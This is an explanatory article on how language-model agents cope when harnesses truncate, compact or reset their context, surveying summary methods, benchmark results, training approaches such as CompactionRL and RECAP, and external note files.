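# How language-model agents keep working when their context is summarized or cleared

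## What an agent keeps and loses when its context is cleared

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, to carry out a task over many steps, such as repairing a large piece of software, researching a question across many documents or playing a video game to the end. The model keeps no memory from one step to the next. It can use information about earlier work only if that information is in the text it receives at the current step, and that text has a maximum length. Work that lasts hours or weeks produces more text than the maximum allows, so the program around the model has to remove some of it, and the agent has to continue from what remains. Engineers call managing this problem context management or context engineering.

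### The agent loop

A language model is made up of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights before anyone uses the model, and they normally stay the same throughout a task. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of about 1.33 tokens per English word.

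The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, compares it to "working memory", as distinct from the large body of text the model was trained on. Standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, messages and tool results all count toward the limit. So does the model's own output, including the reasoning it writes before it answers.

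The harness (some sources say "scaffold") is the program that feeds the model this text, runs its tools and manages its context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times before the model writes its final message.

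Codex keeps these requests stateless, so the server does not need to store anything between them. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. The agent can refer to the command it ran a minute ago only because the harness has just sent that command back to it. Bolin also notes that the main product of a coding agent is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, while the closing message mostly confirms the work. That code stays on the disk even if the prompt is summarized or cleared.

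The prompt grows with every step, and when it no longer fits the context window, the model's server rejects it with an error. The agent can then continue only if the harness shortens the history.

### Four ways to cut the history

The crudest method is truncation, in which the harness drops older text and puts nothing in its place. Some chat products do this on what Anthropic calls a "first in, first out" basis. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with a version of truncation in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*. When an agent's history filled 30% of the window, the harness kept the last three turns and discarded the rest. At its next step, the agent can read those turns word for word, along with whatever the harness always sends, such as the standing instructions. The remaining text may not show that anything was removed.

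A harness can also keep the conversation and clear only old tool results, such as the contents of files the agent opened long ago. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version that, by default, starts clearing at 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent results. A short placeholder replaces each older result. All messages and tool calls stay in the context, including the record of which files the agent opened, so the agent can reopen a file to get its contents back. In a demonstration by He (2026), in *Context engineering*, a guide for developers who use Claude, clearing two of three long documents cut the history from about 128,740 tokens to 43,060.

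Compaction replaces older parts of the context with a shorter version, usually a summary that the model itself writes. Harnesses differ in what they leave standing beside the summary:

- Pi, an open-source coding harness, sends the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the summary and roughly the last 20,000 tokens of the conversation unchanged, according to Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026).
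- The research harness in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt, the summary, and the agent's last action with its result.
- Anthropic's client-side version replaces the entire message history with the summary. In the example that the company gives, a history of almost 100,000 tokens comes down to two or three thousand.

The *RECAP* harness keeps an instruction in the user's first message word for word. Anthropic's client-side compaction keeps it only if the summary repeats it, and the same is true of Pi once that message is no longer recent. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) stresses that whatever the harness leaves out does not reach the model at any later step of the session. When Codex compacts its context, part of the replacement is now an encrypted item that only OpenAI's servers can decode, so a user cannot check what it contains.

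A context reset removes the most, since the agent starts again with an empty context and can read only its instructions and any notes or files that the harness loads or the agent opens. Earendil, which develops Pi, warns that a fresh start discards earlier decisions and unresolved work, but says it can still be a good idea because models produce worse output as their context grows. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how Claude, while playing Pokémon, read its own notes after each reset and continued training sequences in the game that lasted hours.

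### Where the past can survive

After an agent's context is summarized or cleared, its past can influence what it does only through the text still in the context (chiefly the summary and any recent turns), its external notes, and the world it has been working on. External notes are text that the agent writes outside its context window and can read again later, such as a progress file. The world includes edited source code, saved games, and emails already sent. The model's weights hold what it learned in training, which may include a great deal about Pokémon or databases in general, but nothing about what has happened in a particular game or database since the task began.

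*KVMem* (2026) gives a short argument that a summary cannot preserve everything. A harness turns a history H into a summary C(H). Because the summary is shorter than the history, there are fewer possible summaries than possible histories, so some different histories H₁ and H₂ must have the same summary, C(H₁) = C(H₂). Once only the summary remains, the model receives identical input in both cases and cannot work out from it which history was real, however intelligent the model is. A larger summary makes this less frequent but does not rule it out. Choosing what to keep would require knowing in advance which details will matter, and a sentence that looks unimportant during compaction may turn out to be decisive later.

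That argument concerns only the summary, though. If H₁ and H₂ also left different files on the disk, the agent can tell them apart by looking at the files. An agent can recover information that is still available in the world, but information that existed only in the context is lost unless the summary or the notes contain it. He draws the same distinction between tool results that an agent can fetch again and the dialogue and reasoning that it cannot.

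Material an agent can fetch again can take up far more of its context than material it can't. In He's worked example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read eight long scientific reviews, took notes and wrote a comparison. By the end the context held 335,279 tokens, of which 96% were the text of the reviews, 1.7% were the agent's own commentary, and about 0.1% (some 357 tokens) were the user's instructions. When He ran the task again with compaction, a summary of 2,783 tokens replaced the history. He searched the summary for six details and found all three central facts but none of the three obscure figures from the appendices. This was a tiny test, but the loss was of a harmless kind, because the agent could have recovered the figures from the reviews with one tool call, which it could not have done for a lost sentence of the user's instructions.

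An agent has to look for the information it can still recover. Woolford and Suzuki (2026) observe in *Wait...what was I doing?* that an agent that does not know what the harness removed has little reason to search for it. Some harnesses add text meant to give the agent a reason. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reprints the text that Codex's command-line program places before a summary. It introduces the summary as the work of another language model and adds, "You also have access to the state of the tools". From this, the agent can learn that the files are still there to inspect.

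A harness can also let the agent recover what was cleared from its context. Claude Code saves the complete transcript to disk and tells the model where to find it, so the agent can look up a remark that was previously only in its context. Pi's default compaction offers no tool for doing this.

### One compaction, worked through

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to speed up a slow page on a website and adds, "do not touch the database." The agent first tries serving stored copies of finished pages. Visitors then see out-of-date prices, so it undoes the change. Next it moves the price calculation into a separate module, because two other pages need the same figures. It edits three files. The context then reaches the harness's threshold, and a summary replaces the older history. The summary reads: "Task: make the product page faster. Moved price calculation into its own module. Next: update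 the tests."

The edited files remain intact. The summary covers the work only loosely, but the agent can see exactly what it did by opening the files or listing the changes in version control.

The agent removed its failed attempt at storing finished pages, so nothing in the code shows that the idea was tried or why it failed. If the idea comes up again, the agent can rediscover the problem by repeating the experiment. It loses only time, provided that it notices the stale prices again.

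The reason for the design is harder to recover. A reader can see from the new module what the agent built, but might guess wrong about why. The agent could later decide that the module is needlessly complicated and fold it back into the page, defeating its purpose. A one-line comment in the code would have preserved the reason.

The user's rule is lost completely. It existed in one message, and the database looks the same with or without it. In *KVMem*'s terms, a history where the user gave the rule and one where the user didn't have now led to the same summary and files. If adding an index to the database is the obvious way to make the page even faster, the agent has no reason not to add one. Breaking the rule may not produce an error either, so the agent can't count on discovering the mistake later, as it could with the stale prices. Only a person can restore the rule, unless the harness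 resends the original request or the user had put the rule in an instruction file, such as the `AGENTS.md` that Pi loads with every request.

A good summary would have saved all of this, and harnesses prompt models to write one. Anthropic's default prompt for client-side compaction includes instructions to record the user's constraints, the reasons for decisions and the approaches that did not work. The Codex prompt covers constraints and key decisions but does not mention failed attempts. How often models follow these instructions has to be measured.

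Woolford and Suzuki found a case of a lost decision in a coding session with the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. The user, played by another model, asked why text copied from a terminal window had stray line breaks and spaces, and requested a fix. The agent found a way to do exactly what the user had requested and decided to use it, but it stated the decision only in its reasoning, which Pi does not pass to the summarizer. Compaction happened before the agent had built anything. Afterwards, the agent produced a workaround and wrongly told the user that the approach it had chosen earlier was impossible. The researchers then restarted the session many times from just before the compaction. With compaction switched off, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. This is one case with one fairly small model, but the control runs make it hard to attribute the failure to anything except compaction.

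### Why a larger window does not remove the problem

Breunig (2026) recalls in *The State of Context Engineering* that when Google's Gemini 1.5 raised the size of the context window from about 128,000 tokens to a million in 2024, people hoped developers could simply put everything into the context. Meta's Llama 4 Scout later offered ten million tokens but never caught on. The leading models now usually have windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic gives that figure for its current Claude models and 200,000 for older ones, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Several open-weight models stop at around 256,000. For comparison, Belcak and colleagues put *War and Peace* at about 753,000 tokens.

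Long tasks outgrow even these sizes. He's agent took in 335,279 tokens in five turns, and the server would have rejected its fourth request on a model with a 200,000-token window. At about 41,000 tokens per document, some two dozen such reviews would fill a million-token window. Li and colleagues cite an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem for one model on SWE-rebench, a set of software-repair tasks. That total probably counts the same history again each time the harness resends it, since it averages only about 52,000 tokens per turn. It is therefore better evidence of how many tokens a model processes over a long task than of how long its history becomes.

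Models also use a very full window less well than a nearly empty one, which engineers call context rot. Anthropic attributes this partly to the transformer, the design behind current language models, which relates every token to every other. A context of n tokens contains n² such pairs, so doubling the length quadruples the relationships the model has to capture. Anthropic also points to training data, where long texts are rarer than short ones. It describes the result as a gradual loss of precision rather than a sudden drop.

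Anthropic defined context rot in 2025 as a decline in recall, the ability to find a fact in the text. Recall has since become the strong point of the best models. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens and found that recall held fairly steady but state tracking did not. In one state-tracking task, the model reads about balls under cups and a long series of swaps, then has to give the final positions. Each swap is easy to follow, but missing one makes the answer wrong. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, scores on state-tracking tasks and on tasks that require learning a pattern from many examples fell by as much as 80%. At 512,000 tokens, models as strong as GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were often no better than naive baselines on three of the state-tracking tasks.

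The researchers told the models not to rely on code, which a working agent could use to track the swaps, and newer models have come out since. Still, long tasks require similar state tracking. An agent that has edited a file forty times needs to know what the file looks like now, and rereading it can work better than relying on a context that contains all forty edits.

Long contexts also cost more. Belcak and colleagues calculate that each generated token costs 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one, depending on the model. For both reasons, harnesses tend to shorten the context long before the window is full. Compaction on Anthropic's servers starts by default at 150,000 tokens, so an agent with a million-token window can have its context compacted for the first time while 85% of the window is unused.

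## How compaction works and what it costs in performance

When an agent's context is running out of space, most harnesses have the model write a summary and then build a new context around it. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps in mathematical notation. The paper uses the procedure to train models, but its description is also reasonably accurate for ordinary harnesses.

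### The procedure step by step

After t steps, the agent's history is

hₜ = (s, u, z₁, z₂, …, zₜ)

Here s stands for the standing instructions, u for the user's request, and each z for one step, which consists of the model's response and the result from its tools. Compaction treats each step as a unit, so it never separates a command from its output.

The harness allows the history a token budget C, which may be the whole context window or only part of it. If |hₜ| is the length of the history in tokens, compaction starts when the remaining space falls below a threshold T_comp:

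C − |hₜ| < T_comp

Li, Hou and colleagues set T_comp to 10,240 tokens, which was also the most the model could write in one response. With a budget of 80,000 tokens, an agent therefore worked until its history reached about 70,000 tokens.

The harness then adds a summary request, q_sum, to the end of the history, and the model responds with the summary, Sₜ. The request in these experiments lists nine items to cover, including the files the agent has changed, the errors it encountered, every message from the user, and the work still to do. The model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so it would probably write a different summary if it were given the same history again.

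Finally, the harness builds the new context:

h̄ₜ = s ⊕ u_resume(Sₜ) ⊕ (the last k steps)

The symbol ⊕ means joining pieces of text. The standing instructions come first, unchanged, followed by a fixed template, u_resume, that contains the summary. The last k steps come after that, word for word, and k is normally 2. The template also contains a notice that an earlier conversation ran out of context, and instructions to carry on without asking questions and to rely on the last k steps for the latest state of the work. The user's request u is no longer a separate term in this formula. The harness quotes it in the summary request, and the model has to carry it over into the summary.

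The agent then continues from h̄ₜ until the context fills up again. At the next compaction, the model summarizes the old summary along with the history since then. A detail from the first hour of a long task is still available in the last hour only if every summary in between includes it or the agent can find it elsewhere.

### What harnesses keep and what they ask for

Widely used coding harnesses usually wait to compact until the context fills 90–95% of the window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's servers compact much earlier, at 150,000 tokens by default. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from Anthropic to developers to compact earlier still, at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks.

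The agent system OpenClaw keeps a set number of messages from the beginning of the conversation and some recent ones word for word, and summarizes everything between them (Min and Chen, 2026, *Prune the Summary, Not the History*). OpenCode, the open-source coding harness that Salle and colleagues used, carried over only the standing instructions, the summary and an instruction to continue.

Keeping the most recent steps may matter less than expected. Li, Hou and colleagues tested their trained model on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair problems. It solved 66.4% of them when the harness kept the last two steps and 66.0% when it kept none. But they had trained this model to write good summaries, and the recent steps might help a model more if it writes poor ones.

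The prompt that requests a summary can affect what the agent does next as much as the text that the harness keeps. Min and Chen collected 29 such prompts from the official repositories of agent systems and found that 21 ask for decisions or next steps. A summary is therefore partly a record and partly a plan, and the agent that reads it later may not be able to tell them apart. The agent system Hermes puts a notice before each summary telling the model to "treat it as background reference, NOT as active instructions".

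### Five methods in one harness

To find out how much the choice of method matters, Salle and colleagues built five kinds of compaction into OpenCode and left the rest of the harness alone. The default was self-summarization. Each of the other four changed one thing about it:

- **Pruning tool outputs.** After every turn, the harness keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent tool outputs and replaces older ones with a placeholder. It does this only if it would free at least 20,000 tokens. The model still writes a summary when the context reaches the threshold.
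- **Saving the history to disk.** As in Claude Code, the harness writes the complete history to a file that the agent can consult. The summary gives the file's location.
- **Discarding reasoning.** The harness removes the model's older reasoning before the summary is due, so the summary draws mainly on messages, tool calls and results.
- **A smaller summarizer.** Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, writes the summary in place of the model doing the task.

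They tested these methods on three benchmarks that keep an agent busy for hours. In PaperBench, the agent reproduces a machine-learning paper by writing the code from scratch, and another model grades it against a detailed rubric. In ProgramBench, the agent rebuilds an existing program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read, and the score is the share of tests the new program passes. PostTrainBench gives the agent ten hours and one GPU to improve a small language model's results on a chosen test.

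The agents were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which have context windows of about a million tokens, and GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a window of 400,000. For self-summarization, Salle and colleagues varied the context length that triggered compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run on average at the lowest setting and twice at the highest. Claude Opus 4.6 compacted 4.9 times at the lowest and 0.7 times at the highest.

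Neither model's scores changed measurably across these settings. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 on PaperBench when compaction began at 260,000 tokens or later, but 0.38 when it began at 160,000, where the model compacted about 28 times per run. Its ProgramBench scores stayed roughly level. Results on PostTrainBench varied too much to show whether compaction affected scores, and Gemini compacted so rarely that its results are weak evidence about compaction's effect.

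No method beat plain self-summarization by more than the statistical uncertainty on any benchmark. Several did worse on PaperBench, though not for every model. The table gives the changes at the 160,000-token setting.

| Change to self-summarization | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prune tool outputs | little change | little change | little change |
| Save the history to disk | little change | little change | 0.38 → about 0.24 |
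| Discard reasoning | no drop | 0.59 → 0.43 | no drop |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 summarizes | little change | 0.59 → 0.43 | 0.38 → 0.18 |

The drop of 20 points in the last row suggests that a harness designer cannot assume a cheap summarizer tested with one model will suit another. Haiku and Opus come from the same company, which might explain why they worked well together. CompactionRL contains a similar experiment with open-weight models, in which the agent was always GLM-4.7-Flash and only the summarizer changed. The agent solved 50.5% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks when it wrote its own summaries, 55.5% when Qwen3.5-27B wrote them, and 49.0% when Qwen3-30B-A3B did. Better summaries alone can apparently raise an agent's score by five points.

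Pruning tool outputs looks like the safest of the cheaper methods. Salle and colleagues cite earlier work by Lindenbauer and colleagues, who found that replacing old outputs with a placeholder let agents solve as many software-repair tasks as summarization did, at lower cost. But those agents worked on much shorter tasks and always kept the original request.

The drop for GPT-5.3-Codex when the harness saved its whole history is harder to explain, since the agent still got a summary and could also consult the saved file. It may be partly chance. Salle and colleagues ran each task only twice per setting. They used three of PaperBench's 20 papers and, for the main scores, two ProgramBench programs. Each point on a PaperBench curve is based on about six runs, so a modest loss for the million-token models could easily have gone unnoticed. The scores also exclude runs that produced no valid submission,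 which were common on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, although no method failed consistently more often than the others.

### Why the scores barely moved

Salle and colleagues attribute the level scores to features the tasks share. The goal never changes, no user adds instructions partway through, and the agent's progress stays on disk, where the agent can reread it. ProgramBench fits this explanation well, since almost all of the agent's progress is in the code, and changing the threshold had little effect even on GPT-5.3-Codex. Scores of this kind can stay level even when summaries drop rules the agent should follow, which happened often in these runs.

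The weaker result for GPT-5.3-Codex on PaperBench may mean that newer models write better summaries and reorient faster afterwards, or that models with million-token windows had more practice in training at continuing after a compaction. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. GPT-5.4 showed no decline even in runs with 16 or more compactions, so compacting more often does not harm every model.

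Agents with compaction do much worse on tasks that depend on information spread across the whole context. Salle and colleagues cite a GPT-5 agent with compaction that scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark in which the agent searches a fixed collection of documents for an answer. The same kind of agent scored 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input. A summary of a few thousand tokens can hold the few facts a search finds, but not all the small details of a whole document.

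Min and Chen compared agents that used compaction with agents that kept their full history. They used AppWorld, in which an agent operates simulated apps on a user's behalf, and OfficeBench, which involves documents, spreadsheets and email. On AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 84.1% of tasks with its full history and 76.8% with OpenClaw's compaction prompt. The share of tasks it completed in all three attempts fell further, from 78.6% to 64.3%. MiniMax-M3's average accuracy on AppWorld fell by about ten points. On OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna lost about three points and MiniMax-M3 gained two.

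Compaction still lowered these agents' performance on AppWorld, even though they always had the original request and the apps and documents preserved much of their work. The researchers used small context windows to force compaction during each task, so their results show that compaction can hurt a capable model, but not how much it hurts one that compacts at several hundred thousand tokens.

### Letting the model choose the moment

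If compaction starts at a fixed threshold, regardless of what the agent is doing, it may come just after the agent has finished part of the task, or halfway through a calculation whose intermediate results it still needs. Li, Zhang and colleagues developed SelfCompact, a method that lets the model choose when to compact and requires no further training.

At regular intervals, measured in tokens for mathematics and in tool calls for web research, the harness adds a short set of criteria to the end of the context, and the model answers either COMPRESS or CONTINUE. The criteria favor compressing when the model has settled a sub-question or is nearing an answer, and continuing when it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. The model must support its answer with exact quotations from its own history. If it answers CONTINUE, the harness deletes the criteria and the answer, and work resumes.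 If it answers COMPRESS, the model writes a summary that replaces everything except the original task. These checks add little computation because the server can reuse what it has already computed for the rest of the context.

The table shows average results on three web-research benchmarks, with the approximate cost per question in brackets. The fixed-threshold methods ran when the history had filled 30% of the context window.

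| Model | No compaction | Summary at a fixed threshold | Last three turns only | SelfCompact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6% ($0.13) | 41.5% ($0.05) | 41.2% ($0.04) | 46.4% ($0.07) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6% ($0.19) | 59.3% ($0.06) | 59.6% ($0.06) | 63.9% ($0.08) |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9% ($0.25) | 54.7% ($0.14) | 55.4% ($0.10) | 59.2% ($0.13) |

SelfCompact did best with all three models, and its advantage was largest on the hardest questions. It cost much less than using no compaction, but slightly more than summarizing at a fixed threshold for two of the models. When GLM-4.7-Flash could choose when to summarize without the criteria, its average fell to 41.0%, about the same as with a fixed threshold. Without the criteria, some models summarized at bad moments and others hardly ever summarized.

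Here every kind of shortening worked better than not shortening the context, the opposite of what Min and Chen found on AppWorld. An agent without compaction had to stop when its context window filled, and before then it had to work with a lot of outdated material.

Truncating to the last three turns did as well as summarizing at a fixed threshold, but truncation doesn't work as well everywhere. On AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 53.2% of tasks when Min and Chen's harness dropped the oldest text, compared with 76.8% when it used summaries. Dropping text also raised the average number of steps from 18.6 to 30.0. A web-research agent can often repeat a search easily, but an agent that is partway through changing things in several apps depends more on knowing what it has already done.

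SelfCompact also improved results on competition mathematics, where Li, Zhang and colleagues tested four Qwen models. On one set of problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 34.2% without compaction and 52.3% with SelfCompact. Much of that gain came from extra reasoning, since compaction let the model write about 93,000 tokens per question instead of 16,000. Summarizing at fixed intervals is a fairer comparison because the model used a similar number of tokens, about 90,000, and it scored 44.9%. SelfCompact beat fixed intervals in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

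### When a summary changes or loses the facts

Li, Zhang and colleagues describe one failure caused by summarizing on a fixed schedule. To answer a question about a mushroom, the agent had to establish four facts, including the year in which a scientist named the species and the name of a film-maker. It verified all four, but a scheduled summary then left them out. The agent guessed "Morel Mushroom"; the right answer was the Medusa mushroom. With SelfCompact, each summary came just after the agent had verified a fact, and all four facts were kept.

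They also counted how often summaries changed whether an answer was correct. When Qwen3-4B worked through a set of olympiad problems with 12 scheduled summaries, its answer went from wrong to correct 1,486 times after a summary and from correct to wrong 1,009 times. Summaries helped on balance, but 40.4% of these changes were for the worse. Skipping summaries whenever the answer was already correct would have raised accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%. A real harness has no answer key, so the difference shows only how much poorly timed summaries can reduce accuracy.

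Some of this loss is random, because the same history can produce very different summaries. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models summarize identical inputs ten times each. For gpt-oss-120B, the standard deviation of summary length was 20% of the average for 4,000-token inputs and 69% for 96,000-token inputs. Content also varied more with longer inputs. A second model scored how similar the summaries were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. Average scores for the four models ranged from 0.65 to 0.83 at 4,000 tokens and from 0.47 to 0.62 at 96,000.

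Summaries also grew much more slowly than the histories they covered. As the input grew 48-fold, from about 2,000 tokens to 98,000, the average summary roughly tripled, from 981 tokens to 3,015. Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a concise one made little difference. Cim and colleagues suspect that the models learned a typical summary length from their training data. They suggest dividing the history into blocks of about 4,000 tokens, summarizing each separately, and joining the results, so that a longer history gets a longer summary.

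The models in this study had 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, and the histories consisted of documents and questions rather than work on a large project. Frontier models may be steadier. The similarity scores also don't measure whether any particular missing fact would have mattered.

Chen and colleagues looked at failures in actual agent runs. In one run, an agent was checking three possible answers to a research question. It had partly verified the correct one, Tom, but the summary listed only the other two, and the agent never returned to him. About 90% of the failures they found were omissions like this one. In another run, the user wanted an agent to remove calls to a function from one file and leave a second file alone. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program. In a third, the agent had identified a circus performer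 as Tom Thumb, and the summary replaced him with someone else.

The agent's later behavior gives little warning of such mistakes, because it is consistent with the faulty summary. To catch them, Slipstream lets the agent continue with its full context while the model writes the summary in parallel. The agent usually takes two to four more steps before the summary is ready. A judge, normally the same model with a different prompt, then checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps relied on and supports the same plan. If not, the harness repairs the summary before the agent uses it.

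This check raised the scores of agents running Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 1.3 to 4.6 on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark. Running the summary in parallel without the check saved time but did not raise accuracy. Chen and colleagues triggered compaction at only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens on the coding tasks, which gave summaries many more chances to fail than in normal use.

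Slipstream saves time because an ordinary agent has to wait for its summaries. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this waiting took up 26–44% of total running time, and Slipstream shortened runs by up to 39.7%.

A summary can also mislead an agent by adding information. Min and Chen examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with OpenClaw's prompt on AppWorld. For 67.7% of the to-do items in them, an automated judge found no source in the tool results or the previous summary. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became a plan to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including those the friend had not asked for.

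In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analyzed, the agent failed by acting on a specific item in a summary. Of these items, 22 had no support in the tool results and three contradicted them. This suggests that faulty items cause failures, but agents also act on items from their summaries in successful runs, and in one of Min and Chen's examples an agent succeeded despite having the same faulty item in its summary. There is stronger evidence from deleting unsupported items before the agent could read them, which raised the share of tasks that agents completed in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. The share rose even though the unsupported items were correct almost as often as the others.

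### Training on task success

These repairs leave the model unchanged, but a developer can also train it to write summaries it can work from. CompactionRL does this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for success, and training adjusts its weights to make the choices that led to success more likely.

Compaction divides an attempt into segments in which the agent either works or writes a summary. Li, Hou and colleagues give every segment the same reward, based only on whether the agent solved the task, so nobody has to define a good summary. If summaries that include exact error messages lead to more solved tasks, the model should gradually learn to include them.

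Sharing the reward creates two technical problems: summaries are much shorter than the stretches of work around them, and an attempt with more compactions has more segments. If each segment counted equally, a token in a short summary would have far more influence than one in a long stretch of work. CompactionRL therefore gives every token equal weight.

The second problem is that a separately processed segment looks as if the reward arrived at its end, even if the agent still had a long way to go. Training relies on a quantity called the advantage, which estimates how much better things went than expected from a given point. CompactionRL shrinks the advantage A of each token according to how much text followed its segment:

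Â = (γλ)ᴺ · A

N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments, and γλ is a number slightly below 1 that reduces the credit for distant outcomes. An early summary therefore gets less credit for the final result than a late one. The formula approximates what the calculation would give if the whole attempt were a single text. The larger of the two trained models scored 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified with both corrections, 60.0% without equal weighting of tokens, and 63.0% without the adjustment for distance.

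GLM-4.5-Air started at 59.8% with compaction, and the complete method raised its score by 6.6 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, its score rose from 21.3% to 26.2%. The smaller GLM-4.7-Flash improved from 50.5% to 56.0% on the first benchmark and from 13.5% to 20.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Only part of this comes from better summaries. When tested with compaction, GLM-4.5-Air scored 62.5% on SWE-bench Verified after ordinary reinforcement learning without compaction, 64.5% after training that included compaction but did not train the summaries, and 66.4% after training that included both. Each step is about as large as the variation between test runs, but training the summaries improved results for both models on both benchmarks. Learning to work with a full history evidently does not guarantee skill at working from a summary. Ordinary training lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's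 score with compaction from 50.5% to 48.2%, although it improved results without compaction.

As training went on, the model's summaries became longer and more detailed. When the researchers left summaries out of the training signal, the summaries became shorter. Training can therefore change the habit of writing brief summaries that Cim and colleagues observed. Z.ai has since used CompactionRL in training its much larger GLM-5.2.

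### Training on the difference a summary makes

A reward for success is a weak measure of any one summary's quality. An agent may fail because of a bad decision made long after a good compaction, and training will still penalize the summary. *RECAP* adds a more direct signal by comparing what the model would do after reading the summary with what it would have done with the full history. Slipstream similarly checks a summary against the agent's next steps.

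At each point, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Write π(· | h, x) for these probabilities when the model has read the full history h, followed by x, the text that the agent has produced or received since the compaction. Write π(· | h̄, x) for the probabilities when it has read the compacted context h̄ instead. The *behavior distortion* of a summary S is

D(S) = E[ Σ KL( π(· | h̄, x) ‖ π(· | h, x) ) ]

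KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The sum runs over every token that the agent writes until the next compaction or the end of the task. E denotes the average over the different ways in which the agent might continue, which in practice *RECAP* estimates from a single continuation. The full training objective is

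J = J_task + λ · E[−D(S)]

The first term rewards success at the task. The second penalizes distortion, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. (This λ is unrelated to the one in CompactionRL's formula.)

The penalty affects training in two ways. Each summary receives −D(S) as an extra reward, so the model learns to write summaries that change its behavior less. The model also learns to act after a compaction more as it would have done with the full history. For each token a that the agent writes, the training signal is

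log [ π(a | h, x) / π(a | h̄, x) ]

Suppose a user has forbidden changes to the database, but the summary omits this rule. The model might give the first token of a database command a probability of 0.01 with the full history and 0.60 with the summary. The signal for that token is log(0.01/0.60), about −4.1, which makes the model less likely to write it in that situation. The signal cannot restore the missing rule. At best, it can teach the model to be more careful after a compaction, while the reward for the summary addresses the omission.

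The researchers tested this on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with a working limit of 32,000 tokens. The baseline also used compaction but was trained on task success alone. *RECAP* raised accuracy from 58.2% to 62.8% on BrowseComp-Plus and from 46.8% to 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified. A version trained and tested with 128,000 tokens and no compaction scored 63.8% and 55.5%, so *RECAP* closed most of the gap on the search benchmark and about half of it on the coding one. The agents also needed fewer tool calls.

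The two parts of the penalty worked much better together. Used alone, the reward for summaries lowered the search score to 56.7% and raised the coding score slightly, to 47.9%. Training only the actions after compaction gave 60.3% on search and 47.1% on coding.

The coding gain also depended heavily on the choice of λ. The researchers chose 0.03 because it did best on a separate set of problems, and it scored 51.1% on the test. Values of 0.1 and 0.3 scored 46.3% and 46.5%, no better than training without the penalty. On the search benchmark, all the values they tried beat the simpler method. Larger models may behave differently, and nobody has yet reported testing *RECAP* on one.

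Another limitation is that the method measures distortion only until the next compaction and treats the history at each compaction as given, so problems that appear later do not count against an earlier summary. If a summary omits a rule that does not matter before the next compaction, training may not penalize the omission.

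## How agents keep notes outside their context

The harness usually controls when the context is compacted, and a fact survives repeated compactions only if each new summary includes it. But an agent can write a note to disk whenever it learns something, and the note stays there through later compactions and context resets.

But a note has no effect until the harness loads it back into the context or the agent opens the file. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) opens with the problem that an agent has to decide what to write down before it knows what it will need. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Memory tool* suggests using notes and compaction together on long tasks, since a fact the summary omits may still be in the notes.

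### Where agents keep their notes

The simplest arrangement is a notes file that the harness always puts in the context. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's memory research, reports that Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of a file called `MEMORY.md` at the start of each session. At roughly four characters per token, 25 kilobytes is about 6,000 tokens, under 1% of a million-token window. But the harness sends those tokens again at every step, and they compete with everything else for the model's attention. Claude Code's documentation warns that models follow a long instruction file less closely than a short one. The harness also loads any wrong entry in that portion of the file into every session. Breunig keeps memory switched off in chat assistants because they mixed up their notes on office work with their notes on a project with a child.

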